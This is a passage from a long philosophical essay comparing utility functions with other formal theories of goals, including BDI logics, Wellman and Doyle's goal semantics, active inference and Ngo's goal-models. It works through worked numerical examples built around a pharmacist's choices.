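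It is also puzzling that Mara could want to change her desires at all. Suppose a good review is worth 2 to her and an evening at home 1.5, so she stays for the reviewer. If she cared less about the review, she would go home, which by her present values is half a point worse. Whatever her present preferences are, they lead her to choose the options she now ranks highest, and different preferences would sometimes lead her to choose others. So if her desires mattered only through their effect on her choices, having different ones could never make her better off by her present standards.

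She escapes this in our first table because her concern for ratings also affects how her days go, whether or not she acts on it. Frankfurt's addict is harder to describe. If his choices define his preferences, he prefers the drug, and by that standard a life without the craving looks like a loss. He says that he values staying clean more and that the craving overpowers him. That makes sense only if we distinguish what he values from what moves him, which mentalists can do but strict behaviourists can't.

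Philosophers also disagree about how much a second-order preference should count when someone acts. According to *Second-Order Preferences and Instrumental Rationality* (2011), second-order preferences don't override first-order ones, and they matter only for actions that change or maintain what we want. On this view, Mara's wish is a good reason to delete the app that shows her the ratings, but it is a reason to go home at ten to six only if going home would weaken the habit.

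*A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* (Ji, 2025) gives the wish a more direct role. In its model, someone likes a preference if she likes behaving as if she had it. Mara may get more satisfaction from giving up a good review to spend an evening at home than from giving up the evening to get a good review. The model describes her by an ideal ranking of outcomes and a rule that determines which available option she compares her choice with. This suits people who want to act like a better version of themselves, but not the psychologist, who wants to have the craving without acting on it.

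### Whether a desire could be a belief about what is good

Perhaps endorsing a desire is just believing it is a good one to have. Some philosophers go further and say that wanting anything amounts to believing it would be good. If they are right, we don't need a separate scale of value, because Mara's wish is already among her beliefs.

A rival view ties desire to action. In a version described by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. (A cruder version, which counts any tendency to act as a desire, implies that a woman who stutters wants to stutter.) If desires are dispositions of this kind, Mara could believe that it would be good to care less without feeling any inclination to act on that belief.

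David Lewis tried to show in *Desire as Belief* (1988) that even a perfectly rational agent's desires can't simply be beliefs about what is good. Let X be "Mara already cares less than she did last year" and let G be "it is good for her to care less". We measure desire from 0 to 1 and assume that her desire for X always equals her confidence in G. A simple case shows the problem. At first, she considers these four possibilities equally likely:

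| | G is true | G is false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| X is true | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| X is false | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Her confidence in G is 0.5, so her desire for X is also 0.5. That fits the averaging formula if X is worth 1 when G is true and 0 when G is false.

Then a friend who knows both answers tells her only that at least one of X and G is true. This rules out the bottom right-hand possibility and leaves the other three equally likely, so her confidence in G rises to 0.67. But her desire for X stays at 0.5, because the value of X is an average over the two possibilities in the top row, which are still equally likely.

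Huw Price replied in 1989 that we should compare her desire for X with how confident she would be in G if she supposed X to be true. That figure is 0.5 both before and after the friend speaks. Lewis answered in 1996 that this version is consistent but has an unwelcome consequence. A possibility described fully enough to settle whether things are good has the same value whatever anyone believes, so all rational agents would have to want the same things for their own sake.

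Alan Hájek and Philip Pettit (2004) questioned another step. The word "good" may express different propositions depending on the thinker's state of mind, just as "here" refers to different places depending on where we say it. If the friend's remark changes what Mara means by "good", her new desire doesn't have to match her confidence in the old G.

One could also reject the assumption in the arithmetic that the values of the top two possibilities stay at 1 and 0 when Mara learns something new. The averaging formula specifies how to combine values at one time, but doesn't require the values of particular possibilities to stay the same after learning. Someone who thinks desires follow beliefs about goodness may expect those values to change.

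Lewis's argument applies only to an exact equation between desire and belief, so the two may still be connected more loosely. Mara may well have first decided that ratings were a poor measure of her work, and come to wish she cared less about them as a result. But if the equation fails, we can't represent her wish by her belief alone, because we also need to know how much she wants the change.

### A button that nobody may ever press

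Demski had another reason for giving up functions on whole worlds. On the reductive view, the agent should be able to compute its utility function, which rules out some simple preferences. In his example, someone gets a utility of 10 if she ever presses a button and −10 if she never does. Each day she is content to wait until tomorrow. If we record a history as a series of digits, with 0 for each day she waits and 1 for the day she presses, a program can search for the 1 and print 10 when it finds it. But if every digit is 0, the program searches forever and never prints −10.

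Jeffrey's approach requires only a probability that she will ever press the button. Say she starts at 90%, with a 45% chance for the first day, 22.5% for the second, and so on, halving each time. Her prospects are worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8. If she hasn't pressed it after one day, they fall to about 6.4, and after four days to −2.8. She can update these figures without finding out what happens in the end. Since pressing the button is worth 10 for certain, she would press it immediately.

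A critical review of the essay on LessWrong questions how general this solution is. The reviewer imagines choosing a computer program at random and having the button go down on day n if the program stops after n steps. We can easily work out what happens on any particular day, but the probability that the button ever goes down is a version of Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute. The reviewer also doubts that we need preferences like these, when researchers don't yet fully understand agents whose utility functions are computable.

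Another reader thought an ordinary utility function could handle the original button. It needs only two outcomes, "someone presses it" and "nobody ever does", with utilities of 10 and −10. The only difficulty is estimating the probabilities, which Jeffrey's theory also needs. Demski conceded that his essay hadn't made much of a case against utility functions as such, and had only described a possibly more useful alternative to one particular view of them. He still thought Jeffrey's theory was more general, because we can translate any ordinary utility function into it by taking expected values, and it also assigns values to propositions that the two outcomes don't cover, such as "someone presses it on a Tuesday".

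The reader's point applies to Mara's wish too. We could treat the four rows of her table as outcomes and their values as an ordinary utility function, and we would get the same 8 and 5.25. So a utility function can represent a meta-goal if its outcomes mention her goals. Ngo's objection was strong only against versions that leave out her goals or require a complete description of the world. With Jeffrey's theory, we don't have to choose the four outcomes in advance.

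The reviewer wanted Demski to say more about this freedom. Someone who learns new physics may still care about human welfare, and it seems natural to let her value welfare directly instead of deriving its value from particles. But a complete theory would need to specify what language her propositions are in and how their values change as she learns. The reviewer suggested infra-Bayesian physicalism as a different approach, which keeps a utility function but replaces ordinary averages with a more cautious way of handling uncertainty. Demski later said that he had combined three separate points in the essay and set up "a false dichotomy for illustration". The points were that beliefs can attach directly to propositions, that values can too, and that uncomputable preferences seem less strange once both do.

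### Wanting what one will want later

So far, Mara has had conflicting desires at the same time. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* distinguishes this from having a single preference that changes with experience. In both cases, the person may or may not identify with what she finds herself wanting.

Eli Tyre suggested describing changing preferences as directions instead of a ranking. Wherever an agent is, it prefers some directions to others, and these preferences may change as it moves. On this view, we can say what Mara wants in her present situation, but not what she wants in general. She could foresee wanting something next year without wanting it now. A commenter objected that this is too permissive, because we can describe any policy by saying that the agent always prefers the direction in which the policy takes it.

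Demski accepted the idea on the condition that you already want whatever you can predict you will want in the future. The condition concerns cases where you and your later self would disagree about what should happen. If Mara will be hungry at eight, she doesn't have to be hungry at noon to meet it, because at noon she can already want to have supper at eight.

Suppose a chain of pharmacies offers Mara a job in which managers read out everyone's ratings each Monday. A star is worth half a point to her now. She thinks that in a year it is equally likely to be worth 2 points or still half a point. The condition works like the rule that today's price should equal the average of tomorrow's possible prices, so she should value a star at 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 points today.

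Demski gives two reasons for the condition. First, an agent that expects to disagree with its later self will usually want to remove the disagreement, by changing either what it wants or how its wants develop. He compares it to a philosopher who doesn't trust her own reasoning. She will want to think differently, but she may not want to stop thinking, since some ways of changing one's mind are good. Second, an agent that has no chance to prevent a change in what it wants will believe afterward that its earlier self was wrong to resist. If it learns from what it now sees as a mistake, it will come to agree with such changes in advance.

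The first reason doesn't require Mara to value stars at 1.25, because she could turn the job down or ask the managers to leave her out on Mondays. The second gives too much authority to Mara's later self. If a year of public praise makes her vain, she will think she used to be wrong about ratings, but that opinion will be a result of the praise, not evidence that the praise improved her.

A foreseen change in what someone cares about is a better guide to what to care about now when it comes from learning something. If Mara expects to discover that patients choose pharmacists by their ratings, and that pharmacists with poor ratings lose the patients who most need help, she already has a reason to care more about ratings. In Jeffrey's theory, she can give "I care more because I learned this" a higher value than "I care more because they praised me every Monday". The price rule doesn't distinguish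 between the two, because it uses only the size and probability of each possible change.

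## Formal theories of goals without a utility function

Abram Demski told Ngo that naive goal theory "doesn't show up to the debate" between formal theories, and Ngo partly agreed. But AI researchers had published formal definitions of goals by 1990, and Ngo proposed a new approach in 2026. We can test Demski's remark by comparing what information about an agent each theory requires and what it lets us conclude. We can also check whether each theory settles a choice like Mara's about the cream, in which two goals conflict and she can't be sure of the result.

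### Deciding on a Saturday clinic

Suppose that on Monday Mara decides to hold a flu vaccination clinic on Saturday. On Tuesday she doesn't reconsider the date. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that an intention like this is a distinct state of mind that can't be reduced to beliefs and desires. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) summarise his view that intentions are partial plans an agent is committed to carrying out. Mara's plan is partial because she hasn't decided who will give the injections. According to *the will*, an essay on the Brains Blog, Bratman gave the clearest account of how intentions sustain themselves by ruling out alternatives and withstanding some temptation.

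Researchers who build on Bratman call their systems BDI systems, for belief, desire and intention. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) lists several things that Bratman expected an intention to do. An intention gives the agent problems to solve, so Mara now has to find a nurse. It rules out conflicting plans, so she turns down lunch with her brother on Saturday. It also makes her track whether she is succeeding, so if the vaccine doesn't arrive, she calls another supplier.

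A utility function doesn't represent any of this separately. If lunch turned out to be worth slightly more than the clinic, Mara would maximize her utility by canceling the clinic, unless the function also included a penalty for changing her mind. Her friends would expect her to keep to the plan without working out whether it was still the best one.

### When to give up

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, turned Bratman's idea into a logic by specifying when an agent may drop a goal. In the version that Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, give, Mara has a persistent goal that p if:

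- she believes that p is false;
- she wants p to be true at some point; and
- she will go on wanting this until she believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that her reason for wanting p no longer holds.

An agent intends an act if it has a persistent goal to have done the act and to have believed throughout that it was doing it. If Mara orders the vaccine by accidentally leaning on her keyboard, she gets what she wanted but hasn't carried out her intention.

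The definition uses no numbers. If we know what Mara believes and wants, we can use it to work out what would make her stop trying. Levesque and his colleagues extended it to teams. Suppose Mara and her assistant are jointly committed to holding the clinic, and he learns that no vaccine will arrive in time. He has to give up that goal, but under the extended definition he still has a goal of making sure they both know it is impossible. We can therefore expect him to phone her. If each of them had only a private goal of holding the clinic, he could go home without telling her.

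But suppose Mara also has a persistent goal of visiting her mother this week, and only Saturday is free. An agent's goals have to be consistent, so the definition implies that she can't keep both once she sees the conflict, but it doesn't specify which one she should drop. In a footnote, Levesque and colleagues say it would be better to give goals changing priorities and let an agent drop a goal that conflicts with a higher-priority one.

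In 1992, Munindar Singh pointed out other faults in the logic. Suppose Mara has a persistent goal that the council mend the pavement outside her shop, and she is never wrong about whether it has. The theory assumes that nobody keeps such a goal forever, and she can drop it only when she believes that the council has mended the pavement or never will. So if she never comes to believe that it won't, the theory implies that it will, even if she never contacts the council. Singh also showed that, under the theory, an agent can't intend to do the same thing twice in a row. Once Mara has rung a bell, she believes that she has just rung it, so having just rung it can't be her goal. The theory also implies that she can't work on two plans at once unless she knows in advance how to fit their steps together.

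Creel and colleagues repaired the theory by assuming that agents don't put off acting forever, and by adding a weaker kind of intention that doesn't require a complete plan. They also tied each act to an expected outcome. For example, someone chopping down a tree can intend every stroke because each one is meant to make a deeper cut than the last. The repaired theory still uses no numbers, but it doesn't help Mara choose between the clinic and her mother.

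### The loop inside a BDI program

Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, describe a program built on beliefs, desires and intentions, which repeats the same steps for as long as it runs. Suppose that such a program looks after the stock in Mara's shop, and the fridge that holds the insulin fails. The program goes through these steps:

1. It reads its queue of events, finds the fridge alarm, and lists its options, such as calling an engineer or asking Mara to move the insulin.
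2. It deliberates and selects one or more of the options.
3. It adds these to its intentions.
4. If an intention calls for an elementary act now, such as sending a message, it performs the act.
5. It adds any new outside events to the queue.
6. It drops the desires it has achieved and the intentions it has carried out.
7. It drops the desires and intentions that have become impossible.

In the practical version, a designer writes a library of plans. Each plan specifies the event that triggers it, the conditions under which the program may use it, and the acts or smaller goals it consists of. This made programs easier to change. After designers replaced rules written in FORTRAN with such plans in one air-combat simulation, changing the pilots' tactics took less than a day instead of two months.

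Designers also have to decide how firmly the program keeps its intentions. Rao and Georgeff's earlier paper distinguishes three kinds of agent. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up when it no longer believes success is possible, and an open-minded one gives up when it no longer has the goal. An agent can combine these, for example by being open-minded about its ends and single-minded about its means.

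The same paper shows how to separate what an agent intends from what it foresees. Someone who goes to the dentist for a filling may be sure that it will hurt, but she doesn't intend the pain. Rao and Georgeff represent her goals by a set of possible futures, which can include a painless filling even though she believes that all fillings hurt. The distinction affects what we expect her to do. If the filling turns out not to hurt, she won't try to bring about the pain some other way. A utility function gives one number to the filling and the pain together, so it loses this distinction.

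### Landing aircraft in Sydney

Rao and Georgeff tested their approach on OASIS, a system on trial at Sydney airport in 1995. It ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once, including one for each arriving aircraft and one that decided the order of landing. The wind could change while the system was still calculating the best order. Decision theory would require a new calculation after every change, which takes time. An ordinary program would ignore the change and run to the end.

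OASIS used commitment as a compromise. The sequencing agent kept to its chosen landing order until it believed that all the aircraft had landed or that the next one couldn't meet its assigned time. It ignored changes in the wind that still allowed every aircraft to land on schedule.

A decision theorist could defend this policy too. If each new calculation delayed the pilots' instructions by a minute and saved an average of twenty seconds in the air, the system would do better by keeping the old order. So commitment can produce good results when time for calculation is limited, and the program doesn't have to establish this before every landing.

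But the sequencing agent used a cost function to choose an order in the first place. The agents for individual aircraft seemed not to need one, because their plans included only routes that used as little fuel as possible. Their designers had already decided how important it was to save fuel when they wrote the plans.

The theory has the same gap at step 2 of the loop, where the program deliberates. Rao and Georgeff start from an ordinary decision tree, with a probability for each chance event and a payoff for each result. They treat the probabilities as beliefs and the payoffs as desires, then reduce both to yes or no. This simplification is useful when nobody has good estimates of the numbers. But if the program wants to land one aircraft at 19:00 and another at 19:01, and can't do both, it can't determine from two desires marked "yes" which matters more. The 1991 paper suggests that an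 agent with several intended acts could deliberate further or pick one arbitrarily.

### A goal, other things being equal

BDI theories take goals as given. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, asked what having a goal implies about an agent's preferences. They found it far too strong to require that the agent prefer every outcome in which it achieves the goal to every outcome in which it doesn't. A hungry monkey has the goal of getting bananas, but it may be worse off with bananas if it slips on a peel, or better off without them if it wins the lottery.

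Their definition instead compares outcomes that differ only in whether the agent achieves the goal. Let g be a condition and let r stand for everything else that the agent cares about. Then g is a goal if

(g, r) ≽ (not g, r)

for every r that could go with both. In other words, the agent never prefers to be without g when everything else stays the same. For g to be a strict goal, the agent must also prefer having it in at least one case. Serving the man is one of Mara's goals, because she would rather serve him than not if she gets home at the same time either way.

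Some things people call goals fail this test. Wellman and Doyle imagine someone who prefers to wear a raincoat when she is out in the rain and prefers not to when she isn't. Neither wearing the coat nor leaving it off is a goal, because her preference depends on whether she is in the rain. "Either I'm out of the rain or I'm wearing my coat" can be a goal, and so can the more basic condition of being dry.

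The result also depends on how we describe the other features. Suppose we list "out of the rain with a coat" and "out of the rain without a coat" as two separate features. If we hold both fixed, we can't compare wearing the coat with leaving it off when she is out of the rain, because putting it on would change them. The only comparisons left are in the rain, where she prefers the coat, so wearing it now counts as a goal. As with Mara's cups of tea, we need to know what she cares about before we can choose a sensible description.

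Wellman and Doyle also prove that, under this definition, the parts of a combined goal need not be goals, so the common planning shortcut of treating each part as a separate goal can fail. Suppose Mara wants to spend a day on an island, and one of her goals is to have both a ferry ticket out and a ticket back. A planner might split this into two goals, one for each ticket. But if she has no ticket back, she may prefer to have no ticket out either, because she could end up stranded. Having the ticket out therefore isn't a goal by itself.

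### What a list of goals leaves open

We can also go the other way and derive preferences from a list of goals. One outcome is at least as good as another if it achieves every goal the other achieves and everything else is the same. For Mara's evening, this rule puts "man served, home by six" at the top, but it doesn't rank "man served, home late" against "man sent away, home by six".

With two goals, this is the only one of the six pairs that the list leaves unranked. The share of unranked pairs grows quickly as we add goals. If Mara has ten goals and can achieve them in any combination, there are 1,024 possible results and 523,776 pairs of results. The list ranks only the 58,025 pairs, about 11%, in which one result achieves everything the other does and more.

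Risk makes the gaps worse. If Mara is sure to finish the cream in time, her two goals settle whether she should mix it. At any lower probability they don't, because some utility functions that fit her goals rank mixing the cream higher and others rank sending him away higher. The table of utilities we gave her at the start could settle the choice.

Wellman and Doyle accept this limit. They regard preferences as fundamental and goals as a convenient approximation to them, which reduces the number of things a planner has to consider and gives it a point at which to stop searching. To guarantee a single rational choice, they say, a theory must also specify how strongly the agent prefers each goal and how the goals interact. Their theory formalises goals, but it supports Demski's suspicion that doing so leads back to utility theory. Boutilier (1994), in *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation*,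 later took a related approach, deriving goals from rough statements about what an agent prefers and what is normally true instead of from exact utilities and probabilities.

### Goals as predictions

Active inference, a theory the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues developed, represents goals as part of a predictive model. The model assigns high probabilities to the observations the agent wants, and the agent acts to bring them about. For example, we could describe an animal as predicting that its body will be at a healthy temperature, and as moving into the shade when it gets too hot.

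A familiar objection is that an agent that only wanted to avoid surprises would find a dark room and stay there. To see how the theory answers it, we need the score that the agent gives each plan. In a common version, the score is

G = −Σ q(o)·log p(o) − I,

and the agent chooses the plan with the lowest G. Here q(o) is the probability that the plan leads to observation o, p(o) is the probability that the agent's preferences assign to o, and I is how much the agent expects to learn.

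Suppose an agent is in a dark room next to a lit one, and its preferences assign a probability of 0.9 to light and 0.1 to darkness. If it has nothing to learn and we use logarithms to base 2, staying scores 3.3 and leaving scores 0.15. Lower scores are better, so the agent leaves. It leaves even though the dark room is predictable, because what it "predicts" in this sense is set by its preferences, which favor light.

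An agent that doesn't mind the dark may still leave out of curiosity. Suppose it could see darkness, a lit room with food, or a lit room without food, and its preferences give each a probability of one-third. Every observation then adds the same 1.6 to the score. But if the agent thinks food next door is as likely as not, looking gives it 1 bit of information, which lowers the score for leaving to 0.6. Staying scores 1.6, so the agent leaves.

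The theory can be consistent with folk psychology even though its formula has no term called "desire". It uses q for what an agent expects and p for what she wants, so we can read an ordinary desire, and its strength, from p. Keeping q and p separate also allows beliefs and desires to respond differently to bad news. If Mara gets home late, she should stop believing that she would be on time, but she has no reason to stop wanting to be.

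But this also lets us treat log p as a utility. To turn Mara's utilities of 10, 6 and 4 into probabilities, we raise e to the power of each one and scale the results so that they add up to 1. Her preferences then assign about 98% to serving the man and getting home by six, 1.8% to sending him away, and 0.2% to serving him and getting home late. If she has an even chance of finishing in time and nothing to learn, and we use natural logarithms, mixing the cream scores 3.02 and sending him away scores 4.02. She mixes the cream because its score is lower. The scores differ by 1, as do the expected utilities of 7 and 6.

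In active inference, unlike in ordinary utility theory, doubling all of Mara's utilities can change her choices, because they compete with information on a fixed scale. Her utilities favor mixing the cream by 1, so if sending the man away would teach her something worth 1.5 on that scale, she would send him away. If we doubled her utilities, the gap would grow to 2 and she would mix the cream. Active inference handles conflicts and risk, but it therefore needs even more exact numbers than utility theory does.

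### A cathedral and a rocket

Ngo's *On Goal-Models* (February 2026) starts from the idea that goals and beliefs can both be predictive models. A world-model represents how an agent thinks the world is, and a goal-model represents how the agent wants it to be. Because they are the same kind of model, we can talk about how far apart they are and about moving from one towards the other, which Ngo thinks makes no sense if a goal is a utility function.

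Ngo contrasts utility functions, which are "global but shallow", with goal-models, which are "local but deep". A utility function is global because it can score almost any possible world. He calls it shallow because typical examples depend on fairly simple features, such as how much of each good someone consumes. Someone who wants to build a great cathedral has a different kind of goal. She has a sense of the ideal cathedral and how its parts fit together, and she keeps making changes that bring her closer to it. She may be unable to score a finished cathedral by its distance from the ideal, or to say what chance of one cathedral she would exchange for a given chance of another. Ngo thinks this is the wrong thing to ask her, because great architects are often people who won't compromise.

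Ngo compares her to a rocket fixed on a target. The rocket checks whether it is on course and corrects its path if it isn't, without calculating how bad it would be to miss by a mile to the left or two miles to the right. He suggests that intelligent agents might steer in a similar way through much more complicated spaces.

This kind of steering works best when the agent is already close to its goal. A chief executive can steer a company by keeping it growing steadily, but a schoolgirl who wants to be a chief executive can't steer towards that yet. Ngo says she first has to choose between plans by how likely each is to succeed. He suggests that people's standards for such choices come from identity. People think of themselves as good, successful or loved, and they choose goals and plans that fit this picture and avoid evidence against it. If he is right, the schoolgirl's choice is also a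 kind of steering, because she is keeping her life in line with who she thinks she is.

One reader asked where identities come from and why some are preferable to others. A reply in the discussion was that people prefer identities that fit their earlier ones, and that the process ultimately goes back to what the brain rewarded in the past. Once someone has built an identity, it can withstand a great deal of punishment, as when people refuse to give up their beliefs under torture. On this account, rewards help explain how Mara came to think of herself as a careful pharmacist, even if she doesn't consider them when she refuses to hand over the tablets.

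### Copying the people who got home

Another commenter offered decision transformers as a simple example of acting on a goal without a utility function. Researchers train a model to predict what happens in records of agents at work, such as people playing Atari games. They then specify that the player wins and have the machine make the moves the model predicts. The method uses no utility function or reward, takes little compute, and works fairly well.

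It also makes a characteristic mistake. Suppose we train a model on 100 evenings when a pharmacist had to decide whether to mix a cream:

| What the pharmacist did | Evenings | Home by six |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed the cream | 90 | 45 |
| Sent the customer away | 10 | 10 |

If we tell the model that the pharmacist got home by six, it mixes the cream 82% of the time, because she mixed it on 45 of the 55 evenings when she got home by then. But she got home by six on only half the evenings she mixed the cream, and on every evening she sent the customer away. The model does what people who reached the goal usually did, which may not be the best way to reach it.

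The commenter adds that such a model does not represent causation. If pharmacists leave their umbrellas at home on sunny days, and few customers come in when it is sunny, the model may leave its umbrella at home to finish early. Its choices also depend on its predictions of its own later actions. Fixing this completely would mean searching through every possible course of events, which can take a lot of computation. And we can't always get an estimate from the model of how likely it is to succeed, so it may not help someone decide whether a risk is worth taking.

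### When a concept turns out to be wrong

A different commenter argued that goal-models would have an advantage when an agent discovers that something it cares about doesn't exist. AI safety researchers call this an ontological crisis. For example, a medieval apothecary might want to balance his customers' four humours and then learn that humours don't exist. If his goal were represented only by a table scoring each customer by how balanced her humours are, the table would no longer be of any use to him. But a goal-model could include the reason he cared about balance, perhaps that he thought people with unbalanced humours suffered. He could then keep trying to relieve their suffering.

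The commenter compares a utility function to a table of a computer program's output for every input, and a goal-model to the program's source code. We can sometimes work out the table from the code, but the table doesn't show how the parts of the code fit together or how to repair it. This is the most promising part of the proposal because it concerns how values change when someone learns, a question the critical review of Demski's essay also raised. But nobody in the discussion specifies how the repair would work. The apothecary could just as well have cared about the humours for their own sake, and then his model would contain nothing to replace them with.

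Ngo calls his proposal "fairly inchoate" because he doesn't know what a world-model is, and he says he hasn't read deeply in the literature on active inference. He is dissatisfied with defining a model only by its predictions, which he likens to defining a parliament by the laws it passes. He wants to know how the smaller models inside a mind reach agreement, a question that also arises for a committee of subagents. One existing method finds the overall prediction that is least inconsistent with all the smaller models. Ngo distrusts any single measure of inconsistency and would prefer the models to settle most disagreements locally, but he doesn't explain how.

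### Conflict and risk

Mara's choice about the cream is hard for goal-models because two of her ideals conflict, and no available act is certain to satisfy both. A commenter on Ngo's essay suggests that people look for a low-cost combination of all their aims and plans, from seeing their family down to booking a particular flight. This could settle the conflict, but assigning a cost to every combination gives a utility function with its sign reversed. An uncompromising architect faces the same difficulty if a taller spire would be closer to her ideal but would have a one in ten chance of collapsing.

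A BDI system could avoid numbers by using the priorities that Levesque and his colleagues suggested. If the clinic has priority over visiting her mother, Mara holds the clinic. But under uncertainty, strict priorities cause the same trouble as when we ranked her options first by the chance of breaking her rule. She would have to give up any number of visits to make the clinic very slightly more likely to go ahead. The designers of OASIS used a cost function to choose the landing order, and Wellman and Doyle would add strengths of preference to a list of goals. Active inference includes both probabilities and strengths of preference from the start.

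Demski was wrong to suggest that goals had no formal theory. BDI logics use no numbers, and they describe commitment, giving up and unintended side effects in ways that a bare utility function doesn't. But the theories that can also determine when Mara should risk being late all need a measure of how much each result matters to her, and Ngo hasn't yet proposed an alternative.

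## What utility theory adds besides formality

Once we have measured how much each result matters to Mara, we can use those values to work out the value of things she has never ranked, such as information. Suppose a customer told her this morning that he might come in after closing for his medicine. She thinks there is a 30% chance he will. Serving him is worth 10 to her, and staying late subtracts 4 whether or not he comes. Going home is worth 0.

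### The price of a phone call

If Mara stays, her expected utility is 0.3 × 10 − 4 = −1, so she would do better to go home, which has a utility of 0. But she could phone him first and stay only if he is coming, in which case she gains 10 − 4 = 6. Assuming the call tells her for certain whether he is coming, it gives her an expected utility of 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 0 = 1.8. The best she can do without it is 0, so the call is worth 1.8. If the interruption lowers her utility by 1, she should still call.

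A friend would give Mara good advice by telling her to find out if it's worth the trouble, but she would still need to know how much trouble is too much. We can use the 1.8 to set that limit. Because the unit of utility is arbitrary, we have to compare the 1.8 with something, and it is 45% of the utility she would lose by staying late. So she should accept up to a 45% risk of wasting an evening in the shop in exchange for knowing whether he will come.

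We can repeat the calculation for other probabilities:

| Chance that he comes | Best choice without calling | Value of the call | Best choice if calling costs 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | Go home | 0.6 | Go home |
| 30% | Go home | 1.8 | Call |
| 40% | Either | 2.4 | Call |
| 50% | Stay | 2.0 | Call |
| 80% | Stay | 0.8 | Stay |

The call is most useful when the chance that he will come is 40%, where Mara has no preference between staying and going, rather than at 50%, where she is least sure whether he will come. This is because the call helps only if it changes what she does. Below 40% she would otherwise go home, so it helps only if he is coming. Above 40% she would otherwise stay, so it helps only by saving her a wasted evening. If calling lowers her utility by 1, she should call when the chance is between one in six and three in four.

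The answer also has to be reliable enough. Suppose the chance is 30% again, but the customer's son answers the phone, and he is right 80% of the time whether or not his father is coming. The probability that he says yes is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. If Mara stays whenever he says yes, the call is worth 0.24 × 10 − 0.38 × 4 = 0.88, which is less than it costs, so she should go home without calling. The son would have to be right about 83% of the time to make the call worthwhile.

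From how much Mara wants other things, we worked out how much she wants to know whether the customer is coming, without asking her. We can't do that with a plain list of her goals.

### Where the 10 and the 4 came from

We made these numbers up. Utility theory gave us only the rule for combining them.

To find Mara's real utilities, we could look at evenings when she has no way of phoning. If she switches from going home to staying when the chance of a customer reaches 40%, the disutility of staying is 40% of the utility of serving him. If she would accept a one-in-four risk of a wasted evening to avoid five minutes on the phone, the disutility of the call is 1. None of these choices involves gathering information, so we can use them to predict that she will call when the chance is 30%, and then test that prediction. If we had instead watched her call and concluded that its disutility was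 less than 1.8, we would have predicted nothing.

Mara may not have such exact preferences. Suppose she can only say that serving the customer adds between 8 and 12 units of utility and that staying subtracts between 3 and 5. The information from the call is then worth between 0.9 and about 2.5 units. If calling subtracts 1 unit, she should call under nearly all of these assumptions, and her friend would probably have told her to do so without the calculation. The calculation is more useful when the effort of finding out nearly outweighs the benefit, for example if Mara would have to drive across town to ask. But small errors in the numbers can then change the answer.

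### Two attitudes to formality

When Abram Demski told Richard Ngo that utility theory adds formality, Ngo distinguished two attitudes to a formal theory. One is that the theory is currently much less useful than our intuitive understanding, but we should keep developing it because it may eventually overtake intuition. The other is that formalising our intuitions has already improved on them, so we should make our arguments in formal terms.

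Ngo had no problem with the first attitude, since most formal theories start out bad and get better. But he thought many people in AI safety had taken the second and treated utility theory as the main way to think about the goals of advanced AI, though he wasn't sure whether Demski was one of them. He thought these people had to show that the theory improves our understanding, because a formal theory of a complicated system can easily make our understanding worse.

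Ngo's example was behaviourism, which he considered more formal than intuitive psychology but less correct. Researchers learned a lot from it about reinforcement learning, in which a person, animal or machine learns from rewards. But he thought psychologists at the time should have developed it as a theory while still using intuitive psychology to understand people. He sees utility theory the same way, as a useful extra perspective that is "highly misleading as a main lens" for arguments about AI risk.

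Demski said that if he thought goals were a better way of thinking, he would probably be working on formalising them. Ngo replied that someone can think in terms of goals and still consider research on utility functions more valuable. Ngo even agreed that utility functions seem to be what we get when we formalise goals, though there are rival formal theories.

Ngo compares utility theory to behaviourism, which was more exact than common sense but further from the truth. The comparison is unfair to mentalists about utility, who do use the theory to talk about states of mind, but Ngo's point doesn't depend on what behaviourists thought about the mind. Whether utility theory has the same fault may depend on the question we use it to answer. For the phone call, the calculation gives a definite answer where intuition gives only a vague one. With Mara's rule about prescriptions, the calculation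 can mislead us. If we write the rule as a penalty of 1,000 and reason from that number, we will conclude that she would break the rule to pay off her mortgage, though her friends know without any calculation that she wouldn't.

### Health points and livers

Ngo had already made a similar point in March 2021, in a discussion under Grace's essay on coherence arguments. He compared utilities to health points, which might help a doctor decide whom to treat first but not help design a liver.

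Daniel Kokotajlo, another AI researcher, liked the analogy but thought it could support the other side. He imagined that someone had found coherence arguments for health points, showing that a rational doctor deciding whom to treat first, or a group deciding which of its members should do something dangerous, ought to give each person a number. Anyone whose number reached zero would very probably die, and similar injuries would lower different people's numbers by similar amounts. A bullet in the thigh might lower anyone's number by five. Kokotajlo thought this would be a huge advance in our understanding of health. Someone would still have to explain the idea of damage, which the arguments would assume, but he didn't think this would detract much from the achievement.

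Ngo agreed that such a system would be great if it helped doctors set priorities, and he compared this to the way economists use utilities. For example, if one patient has 20 points and is losing 5 an hour, and another has 60 and is losing 10 an hour, the doctor has four hours to save the first and six to save the second. She can see that the first patient is more urgent without knowing what is wrong with either.

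She does need to know that to treat them, since the first patient may be bleeding and the second may have taken poison. Ngo worried that doctors who relied on health points to choose treatments or design artificial organs would stop looking for the explanations they needed. He thought that understanding goals similarly requires us to talk about concepts, instincts and desires, and what each does within the mind as a whole. He suspected that AI safety researchers rarely did so partly because they thought they could talk about utilities instead.

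Adam Shimi, who was studying what makes a system goal-directed, offered a compromise. He thought the main mistake was treating every utility function as equally meaningful. A function that only picks out one exact course of events, like Rohin Shah's for the twitching robot, doesn't look like a goal. Shimi expected that researchers could narrow the set of utility functions by thinking about how minds work, until maximising one captured most of what matters about having a goal.

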